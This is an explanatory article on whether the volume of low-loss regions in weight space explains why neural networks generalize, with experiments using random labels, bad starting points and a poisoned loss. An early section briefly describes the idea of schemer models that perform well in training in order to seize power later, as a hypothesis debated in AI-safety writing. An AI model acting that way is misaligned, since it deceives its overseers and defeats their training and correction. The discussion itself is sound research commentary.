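# Basin volume and random sampling of neural networks as tests of counting arguments

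## Counting solutions and measuring their volume

A counting argument in machine learning is a prediction of what training will produce, based on how many possible models of each kind would do well on the training data. By this reasoning, if bad models far outnumber good ones, training will probably produce a bad one. Such arguments once led many people to expect that very large neural networks would fail on new data, and some writers on AI safety now use them to forecast the motives of advanced AI systems. Researchers can test the inference by building bad networks on purpose and measuring the volume they occupy among all possible weight settings, or by drawing settings at random until one fits the training data and checking how it does on other data.

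### Weights, loss and training

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The formula is organized into layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and outputs a score for each class. The arrangement of layers and units is called the architecture, and the same architecture can compute different functions depending on its weights.

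Training adjusts a network's weights to fit a set of examples with known answers. The training loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, starts from random weights, uses a small batch of examples to find which direction of change would lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats with another batch. Parameter space has one axis per weight, so each point in it is a complete network. The loss can be pictured as a height above each point, with SGD moving downhill. A minimum, in the loose sense usual in this literature, is any point where the training loss is about as low as it can go.

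A network generalizes if it also does well on new examples from the same source, which researchers check with a test set kept out of training. A network that fits the training data but does badly on the test set has overfitted. Modern networks look as though they should overfit because they are overparameterized, meaning they have many more weights than they need to fit their data. For example, in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks with at least 75,958 weights and training sets of at most 600 images. Countless settings of such a network's weights reach zero training error, but only some of them generalize.

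Trained networks mostly generalize, but researchers don't agree on why. The common explanation, which Vardi (2022) reviews in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, is that gradient-based training has an implicit bias toward solutions that generalize. The alternative attributes generalization mostly to the architecture, because solutions that generalize may take up most of the volume of parameter space that fits the training data.

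### A count that goes wrong

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a forum post, gives the general form of a counting argument: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. One such argument concerns schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later for their own goals. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote the researcher Joe Carlsmith's version, in which a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, while non-schemers need fairly specific goals.

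A small example shows how the inference can fail. A function that reads 7 bits and answers yes or no has $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so it can be written as a list of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists. One function is the target. Its answers on 64 inputs are the training data, and the other 64 inputs are kept for testing. A function that fits the training data must match the target on the first 64 inputs but can give any answers on the rest, so $2^{64}$ functions fit, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

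Very few of them are any good. The number that make exactly $k$ mistakes on the test inputs is $\binom{64}{k}$, the number of ways to choose which $k$ answers are wrong. Adding these up from $k=0$ to $k=6$ gives the functions with at least 58 of 64 test answers right:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{64}{k} = 83{,}278{,}001.$$

That is a share of about $4.5 \times 10^{-12}$. The typical candidate gets 32 of the test inputs right, with a standard deviation of 4. If all candidates were equally likely, we would therefore expect a network trained on this problem to do no better than coin-flipping on those inputs.

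Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Choosing uniformly at random among the fitting functions gave chance performance on unseen inputs, as it must. Networks trained to zero error on the 64 examples did much better when the target was a simple function. They did poorly on very complex targets, and no learner can beat chance on unseen inputs on average over all possible targets. Counting therefore correctly predicts chance performance for a target picked at random from the $2^{128}$, but its prediction is wrong for the structured targets that people usually care about.

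The same failure appears at larger scale. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, trained networks to zero error on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the ten digits merged into two classes. Their two architectures had errors of 2.3 and 3.1 percent on new images, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On CIFAR10, a much harder set of small colour photographs, the errors were 32 and 34 percent, which is poor but still clearly better than guessing.

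### Many weights, one function

The count treats training as selecting a function, but SGD updates weights, and many settings of the weights compute the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map.

A network for the 7-bit problem might have one layer of 40 units between input and output, with every weight and constant limited to −1, 0 or 1. If a function needs only 5 of the units, the other 35 can have outgoing weights of zero, and then their incoming weights and constants don't affect the output. Each of these idle units has seven incoming weights and a constant, which makes 280 free numbers in total, so at least $3^{280}$ settings, more than $10^{133}$, compute this function. A function that needs all 40 units has no idle units whose weights can vary in this way.

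Idle parts multiply the number of settings more for simple functions, because simple functions leave more parts idle. Reordering the units does not favor simple functions in this way. The 40 units can be put in any of 40! orders without changing the output, but this multiplies the number of settings by the same factor for nearly every function that uses all its units.

In symbols, let $P(f)$ be the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function $f$. If one keeps only the draws that fit the training data, the chance of ending with a function that generalizes is

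$$\frac{\sum_{f\ \text{fits and generalizes}} P(f)}{\sum_{f\ \text{fits}} P(f)}.$$

Counting functions without weighting them is the special case in which every $P(f)$ is equal. In the 7-bit example, the 83 million good functions would have the same total probability as all the bad ones if a good function were, on average, about $2.2 \times 10^{11}$ times as probable as a bad one.

The differences in $P(f)$ are far larger than this requires. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights at random, up to $10^{10}$ times, for a network with 7 inputs and two layers of 40 units. If every function had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been around $10^{-19}$. Instead, some functions appeared many times, and the frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size could reveal. Extending the fitted curve to all $2^{128}$ functions gives a range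 of about 39 orders of magnitude, with simple functions the most probable. That range is an extrapolation, because events with probability $10^{-39}$ are too rare to observe, but the repeats alone rule out anything close to a uniform distribution.

There is also a proof that this kind of redundancy can be enough for generalization. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ whose weights can take any value in a bounded range. They suppose that a smaller network, of width $w$ and depth $d$, already explains the data. The weights now vary continuously, so settings with idle units exactly at zero have no volume at all, and the proof has to find whole neighbourhoods of weights in which the big network stays close to the small one. Those neighbourhoods turn out to be so large that if one draws evenly from all weights that fit $n$ training examples,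 the error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A version of the result survives when an adversary corrupts some of the training labels.

The bound is informative only with a fair amount of data. For the 40-unit network and its 5-unit function, the product in the numerator is 200, more than the 64 training examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The bound also assumes that the small network exists. Nobody could run the procedure in practice, but it is interesting partly because its rule for choosing weights is not biased toward simplicity, so the generalization has to come from the architecture and the data.

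### Choosing a measure

A count doesn't determine a probability until one chooses a measure, a rule for how much probability each part of the space gets. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and a chord of the circle picked at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means. It is 1/3 if one picks the two endpoints uniformly along the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a point uniformly along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint uniformly over the disk.

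For neural networks, it is better to sample weights than functions, because training starts from random weights. Parameter space is unbounded, so weights can be sampled evenly only within a bounded region, such as a box. Many researchers instead use a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, often the one from which training draws its starting weights. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' ReLU network, the choice between even and Gaussian sampling made little difference to the distribution over functions. In Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks, which use a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU, a wider Gaussian weakened the bias toward simple functions, and the trained networks then generalized worse on simple targets.

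Volume predicts what SGD will produce only if SGD lands in regions roughly in proportion to their size. This assumption is empirical, and it could hold for some networks but not others.

### Two volume hypotheses

The name "volume hypothesis" covers two different claims, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence about the other.

One prediction is that the minima SGD reaches will have larger local volumes than minima it could have reached but did not. Local volume is the size of the low-loss region around a single minimum. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define this region as the points that can be reached in a straight line from a trained network, the anchor, without the loss rising above a set limit. They mostly use a stricter variant, which limits how much the network's outputs may differ from the anchor's.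 Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, also measure the low-loss region around individual minima.

Local volume is closely tied to flatness. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly as the weights move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Fan and colleagues point out that a minimum twice as flat along each of $N$ weights has $2^N$ times the volume. The 7-bit network with two layers of 40 units has 2,001 weights, including biases, so doubling a region's width in every direction multiplies its volume by about $10^{602}$. Even a region 1 percent wider in every direction has about 440 million times the volume. Small differences in flatness can therefore outweigh almost anything else, provided they extend across all the weights.

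Scherlis and Belrose also describe a strong form of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights with probability proportional to $\rho(\theta)e^{-L(\theta)}$, where $\rho$ is the density of the starting distribution at the weights $\theta$ and $L$ is the loss. Two equally good solutions would then differ in probability only because of how much space they occupy. They think this is probably false of real networks, because SGD does not sample fairly within a single region. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the chance that training ends in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's size.

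The other claim is about all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, anywhere in weight space. Pakman and colleagues ask which test accuracy most of these weights have, and they say that this differs from the definitions of Scherlis and Belrose and of Fan and colleagues. Their networks have binary weights, so the number of possible settings is finite, and $g(A,Q)$ is the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Physicists call this a density of states. When $A$ is fixed at its maximum, $g$ peaks at the test accuracy that a randomly drawn, perfectly fitting network is most likely to have. If SGD reaches a similar test accuracy, volume can account for most of the generalization. If SGD does much better, something in the training process must be adding to it.

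Pakman and colleagues think good solutions fill the space because of the bias toward simple functions, so they do not regard volume as the deepest explanation even where it works. Whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as on the network, so saying that good solutions fill the space partly restates what needs explaining.

The total volume of a class of solutions is the number of separate regions times their average size, so a class can occupy most of the volume even if the largest single region lies outside it. Suppose one minimum sits in a region of volume 1,000,000 and generalizes badly, while ten million others have volume 1 each and generalize well. A random draw from the combined volume lands on a good solution ten times out of eleven, even though the largest region is a bad one. Fan and colleagues make this point about their own measurements, noting that volume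 could still explain why SGD arrived at a smaller minimum than some alternative if the minimum it reached is one of many with similar test performance.

The same caution applies when a good minimum is larger than a bad one, because there may be many more bad minima. The larger the difference in volume, the more bad minima it would take to offset it. In the 2,001-weight network, if each bad minimum were half as wide as a good one in every direction, it would take about $10^{602}$ bad minima to match the volume of one good minimum.

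## Bad solutions made on purpose with random labels and a poisoned loss

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that fits its training data but fails on new data, so researchers who want to study such networks have to make them on purpose. Between 2016 and 2019, three groups found ways to do this, and later measurements of basin volume built on their work.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR10 with one of the ten classes picked at random. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorizing the images. They trained several standard networks on the true labels and on the random ones. The first two networks in the table are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across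 the whole image. The others have only fully connected layers.

| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

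All four networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on the true labels. On random labels they did about as well in training, but their test accuracy was at the chance level of 10 percent. SGD needed no change of settings to memorize the random labels and took longer only by a small constant factor. The networks also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 percent training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, the training error stayed at zero and the test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

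This was a surprise under the classical theory of learning. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, the theory guarantees that training accuracy is a good guide to test accuracy if the functions a learning method can return form a set of low capacity, roughly one that can't fit arbitrary labels. A network with over a million weights has a high capacity on paper, but SGD might have reached only a small and simple part of what the network can express. In that case, training error on random labels would have been high, but it wasn't. The theorems remain true, but they don't cover these networks. Later explanations mostly appeal to a preference for simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this leaves a gap, because no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to its accuracy on new data. Some assumption about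 the target has to fill that gap. In the 7-bit experiment, for example, networks did well only on simple targets.

Another possible explanation was regularization, meaning any addition to training that favours simpler solutions. Weight decay, also called $\ell_2$ regularization, penalizes large weights, and data augmentation adds cropped, flipped or otherwise altered copies of the training images. Removing both lowered the Inception network's test accuracy on CIFAR10 only from 89.05 to 85.75 percent. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularization helps but is unlikely to be the fundamental reason networks generalize.

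They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each, which shows that bad solutions exist. Their CIFAR10 images were 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so $d = 2{,}352$, and the training and test sets together hold 60,000 images. Such a network with 122,352 weights could therefore be right on all 50,000 training images and give any answers on the 10,000 test images. There are $9^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{9{,}542}$, ways to get every test image wrong.

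For linear models, Zhang and colleagues worked out exactly which of the many solutions SGD finds, and the result doesn't depend on flatness. Consider a model with two weights that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and one training example with input $(1, 0)$ and answer 1. Every setting with $w_1 = 1$ fits, whatever $w_2$ is, and all these solutions are equally flat. SGD moves the weights only along the training inputs, so here it never changes $w_2$, and the starting point alone determines which solution it finds. If it starts from $(0,0)$, it ends at $(1,0)$, the solution with the smallest weights. If it starts from $(0,5)$, it ends at $(1,5)$, and its prediction for the new input $(0,1)$ is 5 instead of 0.

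### A bad starting point

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, showed that deep networks can depend on their starting point too. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random part of each copy and gave every copy its own random label. They trained a network on these copies with plain SGD (no regularization or momentum) until it had memorized them. They then trained it from the resulting weights on the original images with the true labels, again with plain SGD.

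The experiment covered four architectures and four image datasets. In most cases the network still fit the true labels perfectly, about as quickly as from an ordinary random start, but it did worse on the test set, by up to 40 percent on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. Making more randomly labelled copies of each image increased the damage. Creating the bad start required no test images or true labels, so nobody had steered the network toward particular mistakes.

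Liu and colleagues illustrated the effect with a toy problem. They drew 50 points from each of two well-separated clouds in the plane and trained a small network to tell the clouds apart. From a random start, training with plain SGD produced a boundary well away from both clouds. After training on random labels, the boundary twisted around individual points. Training on the true labels then corrected the mistakes but left much of the twisting in place.

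The table gives their test accuracies for ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR10. Momentum, one of the tested additions, makes each training step continue partly in the direction of the previous steps.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
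| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each addition alone repaired most of the damage, and with all three the starting point made no difference. Momentum's success is a little odd, since it isn't usually thought of as a regularizer. It may work mainly by making the steps larger. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually large learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, might also let plain SGD escape a bad start, so they used standard learning rates.

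The ResNet18 that had first memorized random labels still classified 56 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was far higher than we would expect if every function that fits the training data were equally likely.

Distances in parameter space suggest that plain SGD ended where it did because a solution was close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, divided by the size of the final weights. For ResNet18 on CIFAR10, plain SGD moved 0.95 from a random start to fit the true labels and 0.87 to fit the random labels. Starting from the network that had memorized random labels, it moved only 0.21 to fit the true ones. With all three additions the figure was 12.4, although weight decay exaggerates this number by shrinking the final weights.

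These results are hard to reconcile with the strong volume hypothesis that Scherlis and Belrose describe, in which the probability of each final setting of the weights depends only on the starting distribution and the loss. If plain SGD sampled this way, it would not matter where a particular run started. Volume could still predict where SGD goes from typical starting points, because random initialization would practically never produce the weights of a network that has memorized random labels. But a prediction about training has to specify where training starts as well as the volume of each kind of solution.

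Training a network on random labels can speed up or slow down its later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images. In some settings, the second round was faster than training from scratch because the first layer had already adapted to the main ways in which the images vary. In other settings, it was slower because the later layers had become too specialized. In their main example, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower than from scratch in both cases, so faster training did not mean better generalization.

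Correct labels can also produce a bad start if there are too few of them. In *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025), networks trained first on 2 percent of the data and then on all of it performed worse than networks trained on all of it from the start. Performance dropped more than it did when networks trained first on heavily corrupted images.

### How training escapes a bad minimum

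Plain SGD cannot leave a perfect fit. If the loss on every training example is zero and can't go lower, then every example's gradient is also zero, so no batch moves the weights. This holds whether the minimum is good or bad, sharp or flat.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied what happens when fresh random errors in the labels keep SGD moving. They proved that under certain smoothness assumptions SGD then approaches a point where a different quantity levels off, namely

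$$L(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}.$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the strength of the label noise and $B$ the batch size. The term $R$ penalizes sharpness. For small learning rates, it is about a quarter of the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. Higher learning rates, stronger label noise and smaller batches therefore all favor flat minima more strongly.

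They tested this on a ResNet18 that they had spoiled with Liu and colleagues' method, so that it had 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR10 but only 48 percent test accuracy. SGD with label noise, which flipped labels with a probability of 0.2, brought the test accuracy to within 1 percent of what ordinary SGD reaches from a random start. The curvature fell as the test accuracy rose, so the bad minimum was sharper than the good ones, as expected under the volume hypothesis. Plain SGD would still have stayed in the bad minimum, so a larger region elsewhere matters only if something in the training process can move the weights there.

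Ordinary random starting weights can also lead to bad solutions if their scale is too large. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) changed only the scale of the starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5, in a nine-layer network on CIFAR10. With plain SGD at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, the networks fit over 99.5 percent of the training data at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left this gap essentially unchanged. With Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each weight, the gap was 4.3 points. A standard recipe with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation removed the gap and gave 94.2 percent test accuracy.

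The effect of weight decay follows roughly from how much it shrinks the starting weights. Each step shrinks them by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. If $T$ is the sum of these fractions over training, about $e^{-T}$ of each starting weight remains. In one of Das and colleagues' runs, $T$ was about 0.94, which leaves 39 percent, and the gap was still 17.4 points. With stronger decay, $T$ was about 4.7, which leaves less than 1 percent, and the gap fell below one point. They treat this calculation as a guide for networks like theirs, not as a theorem.

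Das and colleagues conclude that in practice the preference for simple functions comes from regularization during training rather than from the bias of randomly drawn weights that Valle Pérez and colleagues measured. Their evidence is less direct than it looks. Their networks use batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and largely cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it. Larger starting weights therefore hardly change which functions the network computes at the start, but they make each SGD step smaller relative to the weights. Part of the gap in test accuracy could come from these smaller steps, and that part is weak evidence about whether a bias over functions survives training. The experiment does show that two ordinary random starts can lead plain SGD to perfect fits with very different test accuracies.

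### The poisoned loss

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam and colleagues, 2019) examines why optimizers avoid bad minima so reliably. Huang and colleagues first compared a ResNet-18 with 269,722 weights to a linear model with 298,369, whose inputs were an image's pixel values and products of pairs of them. Both fit the CIFAR10 training set perfectly, but the ResNet-18 reached 92 percent test accuracy and the linear model 49 percent. They then trained a VGG13 network with 13 optimizers, two of which don't use gradients. Every version generalized far better than the linear model. They took this as strong evidence that generalization comes in large part from the shape of the loss and not from the choice of optimizer alone.

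If the shape of the loss is responsible, one explanation might be that bad minima are rare, or far from where training starts. To check this they built some, using a loss that rewards the right answers on one set of examples and wrong answers on another:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\beta)\,\underset{\text{training set}}{\text{average}}\bigl(-\log p\bigr) + \beta\,\underset{\text{poison set}}{\text{average}}\bigl(-\log(1-p)\bigr).$$

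The poison set consists of further examples from the same source as the training set, and $p$ is the probability that the network gives to an example's correct class. The first term is the usual training loss. The second term is small when the network gives the correct class a low probability on the poison set. In this term, an example's loss is about 4.6 when $p = 0.99$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.01$. The poison factor $\beta$ is the fraction of each batch that comes from the poison set, so $\beta = 0$ is ordinary training. Raising $\beta$ produces networks that generalize worse.

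Neither term can be negative, so if training brings the total close to zero, both terms are close to zero and the network is also at a minimum of the ordinary training loss. It fits the same training data as a normal network and differs only in its outputs on other inputs.

Huang and colleagues first used the poisoned loss on the swiss roll, a toy problem with two classes of points that wind around each other in a spiral. They trained a network with ordinary SGD, saved its weights after every tenth pass through the data, and started a separate run with the poisoned loss from each saved point. Every poisoned run ended at a bad minimum near its starting point, with nearly perfect training accuracy and a test accuracy below 53 percent, where guessing gives 50. The ordinary SGD run passed all of these minima and finished with 98.5 percent test accuracy. Huang and colleagues plotted the path with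 t-SNE, a method for flattening high-dimensional data into two dimensions that distorts distances, so the plot is only a rough guide to how close these minima are. But the distances Liu and colleagues measured also suggest that bad solutions lie close to most starting points.

They repeated the exercise on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house-number digits. It comes with 531,000 extra images, which they could use as poison. Ordinary training gave a network with 97.1 percent test accuracy, and poisoned training gave one with 28.2 percent. Both networks had 100 percent training accuracy and the same architecture, starting weights and settings apart from the poison factor.

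A poisoned network has to be pushed constantly toward wrong answers during training, so it shows that bad minima exist near the path of SGD but not that SGD would ever enter one. Liu and colleagues' networks did reach bad minima through ordinary SGD on the true labels, from a deliberately bad starting point.

### Measuring the volume of a basin

Huang and colleagues plotted the loss around the two kinds of minima and found that the bad ones were sharper. They explain this in terms of margins, the distances between the training points and the boundary that separates the classes. A small random change in the weights shifts the boundary slightly. If the boundary is far from every training point, the points stay correctly classified and the loss stays low. On the swiss roll, the ordinary network had a boundary of this kind. The poisoned network left many training points on small islands of the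 correct class or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, so even a slight change in the weights would misclassify them.

To turn sharpness into volume, they defined the basin of a minimum as the surrounding points with a loss below 0.1. They estimated its size as follows:

1. Pick a random direction $\phi$ in the $n$-dimensional space of weights.
2. Move away from the minimum in that direction until the loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance travelled, $r(\phi)$.
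3. Repeat this for 3,000 random directions.
4. Raise each distance to the power $n$, take the average, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

In symbols,

$$V = \omega_n\,\mathbb{E}_\phi\bigl[r(\phi)^n\bigr], \qquad \omega_n = \frac{\pi^{n/2}}{\Gamma(1+n/2)},$$

where $\omega_n$ is the volume of the unit ball and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With only two weights, $\omega_2 = \pi$. If half of the directions gave a distance of 1 and half gave a distance of 2, the average of $r^2$ would be 2.5, and the basin would have an area of $2.5\pi$.

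Huang and colleagues varied the poison factor to obtain networks with a range of test accuracies. The worse a network generalized, the smaller its basin was, and this correlation held for several choices of the loss cutoff. On SVHN, the basins around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones.

A modest difference in width is enough to produce a number like this. Huang and colleagues give 269,722 weights for the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR10. If their SVHN network, also a ResNet-18, had the same number, the ratio of radii needed for a volume ratio of $10^{10{,}000}$ would be

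$$10^{10{,}000/269{,}722} \approx 1.089.$$

So a basin whose radius is about 9 percent larger in every direction has $10^{10{,}000}$ times the volume. This fits their remark that the differences in width don't look very dramatic in pictures of the loss.

Huang and colleagues infer that an optimizer would almost never find a bad minimum by chance, but bad minima could be numerous enough to offset their smaller basins. Each image of a digit has nine wrong answers, so 10,480 images allow more than $10^{10{,}000}$ sets of wrong answers, and SVHN's extra set has about fifty times as many images. If each set of wrong answers had its own basin, as large as the bad basins Huang and colleagues measured, the bad basins together could match the volume of a single good one. It isn't known whether the network can produce that many of these sets while still fitting the training data, and there are many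 versions of good solutions too. The measurement therefore doesn't establish which kind fills more of the total volume.

The estimate is also rough. When $n$ is in the hundreds of thousands, the average of $r^n$ depends almost entirely on the longest distance in the sample, a bias that Scherlis and Belrose later worked to correct. Another difficulty is that doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network and halving those of the next leaves the output unchanged but may change the distances to the edge of the basin. Huang and colleagues dealt with this in their plots of the loss by scaling the network's filters to a standard size, but they still listed the right definition of volume among their open questions. The ordering of good and poisoned minima still seems fairly robust, since Fan and colleagues found it again on MNIST and CIFAR10, with a minor exception for light poisoning on CIFAR10.

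### A problem where the flat solution is the wrong one

If networks generalize because good solutions happen to be flat, we should be able to make them fail with a problem whose good solution is sharp. Huang and colleagues tried this with red and blue points arranged in rings. A person would separate the classes with a circle between the innermost red ring and the innermost blue one. When the gap between these rings was wide, a network trained with SGD consistently found that circle.

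They then pinched the rings together until there was almost no gap. A circle would still separate the points perfectly, but it would pass so close to every point that a small change in the weights would misclassify many of them. SGD no longer found this solution. In the two runs they show, which differ only in random seed, the boundary picked out red points individually and curved away from the more numerous blue ones.

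This is better evidence for the role of flatness than the poisoning experiments, because Huang and colleagues changed only the data and trained the network normally, without pushing it toward wrong answers. However, they inferred the circle's sharpness from its narrow margin and did not report a measured volume for it. The experiment also covers only one toy problem, and a narrow gap could make the circle hard for SGD to find for reasons other than its volume. Still, the volume explanation predicts this failure, because a large basin goes with a boundary that stays far from most of the training points, and on the pinched rings a person would choose a different boundary.

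## A better estimate of local volume, from digit classifiers to a small language model

Scherlis and Belrose, of the research organization EleutherAI, found that Huang and colleagues' method can underestimate a basin's volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They reduced the error and applied the improved method to larger networks, including a small language model.

### The neighborhood of an anchor

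Local volume is the size of the anchor's neighborhood, the region that straight lines from the anchor can reach before some cost exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. This region is a star domain, and Huang and colleagues' procedure in effect measures one too. A star domain leaves out low-loss points behind a ridge or around a bend, so the local volume can be smaller than the volume of the connected low-loss region around the anchor.

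The cost can be the training loss. For their stricter variant, Scherlis and Belrose use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a network's predicted probabilities have moved from the anchor's:

$$C(\theta) = \text{average over inputs } x \text{ of } \sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the anchor and the network with weights $\theta$ assign to the possible answers $y$. If the anchor gives two classes 90 and 10 percent and another network gives them 85 and 15 percent, the divergence is about 0.011 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), slightly above the usual limit of 0.01 nats. A neighborhood therefore contains only networks that make nearly the same predictions as the anchor.

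A neighborhood based on training loss can include networks that fit the training set but disagree about new images. Measuring KL divergence on held-out images excludes most of these. KL divergence also needs no labels, and it is always zero at the anchor, so it works for a half-trained network that isn't at a minimum of the loss. However, the volume hypothesis is about training loss. Scherlis and Belrose expect KL neighborhoods to be a good proxy because the curvatures of KL divergence and training loss are closely related.

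### Infinite volumes and rescaled weights

Some neighborhoods are unbounded in some directions. In one experiment, several pixels were blank in every validation image of a handwritten digit. The weights attached to those pixels could take any value without affecting the outputs, so the plain volume was infinite.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved more generally that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the connected low-loss region around any minimum has infinite volume, provided neither layer's weights are all zero. Multiplying the $n_1$ weights into the hidden units by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the $n_2$ weights out of them by $\alpha$ leaves the function unchanged, but it multiplies the volume of a small patch of good weights by $\alpha^{n_1-n_2}$. The patch can therefore grow without limit if $n_1$ and $n_2$ differ,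 and if they are equal, there are infinitely many separate copies of it, all of the same volume. Measured by volume, every such minimum is equally flat. The same rescaling can also make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp when sharpness is measured by the steepest curvature.

A star domain leaves out most of the rescaled copies, because they lie along a curve rather than a straight line. But its plain volume depends on how the weights are scaled. Suppose we take the 7-bit network with two layers of 40 units, double the 320 weights and constants of the first layer, and halve the 1,600 weights that connect it to the second. The function stays the same, but the volume of its KL neighborhood changes by a factor of $2^{320-1600}$, or about $10^{-385}$.

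Scherlis and Belrose therefore replace plain volume with Gaussian measure, the probability that a draw from the network's starting distribution lands in the neighborhood. This probability can't be infinite. Rescaled copies of a network still get different values, but the differences have a clear meaning, because a random draw is less likely to land near a copy with a smaller value. The Gaussian is centered at zero, so a network whose weights have grown large during training can get a low probability even if its neighborhood is wide.

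### Why random directions miss the volume

The older estimate is based on the average of $r^n$, where $r$ is distance and $n$ is the number of weights. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over enough runs would equal the true volume, but in practice almost every run gives an answer that is far too low.

An ellipsoid with 1,000 axes shows why. Suppose half of the axes have radius 1 and half have radius 10. The volume of an ellipsoid is the product of its radii times the volume of the unit ball, so this one has the volume of $10^{500}$ unit balls. If a fraction $s$ of a direction's squared length lies along the short axes, the distance to the edge in that direction is given by

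$$\frac{1}{r^2} = \frac{s}{1^2} + \frac{1-s}{10^2}.$$

In 1,000 dimensions, almost every random direction has $s$ close to one half. Then $1/r^2 \approx 0.505$ and $r \approx 1.41$, which implies a volume of only about $10^{148}$ unit balls. Even the largest $r$ among 3,000 random directions would typically imply a volume of about $10^{180}$ unit balls.

The missing volume comes from very rare directions. When 99 percent of a direction's squared length lies along the long axes, $r$ is about 7.1 and $r^{1000}$ is roughly $10^{850}$, but only about one direction in $10^{350}$ meets this condition. Multiplying $r^{1000}$ by that fraction gives the correct $10^{500}$, but no feasible sample would include such a direction.

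In general, the volume of an ellipsoid depends on the geometric mean of its radii, while the squared distance from the center to the surface in a typical direction is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii, which depends mostly on the short axes. Real networks have many more weights than this example, and their curvatures differ far more.

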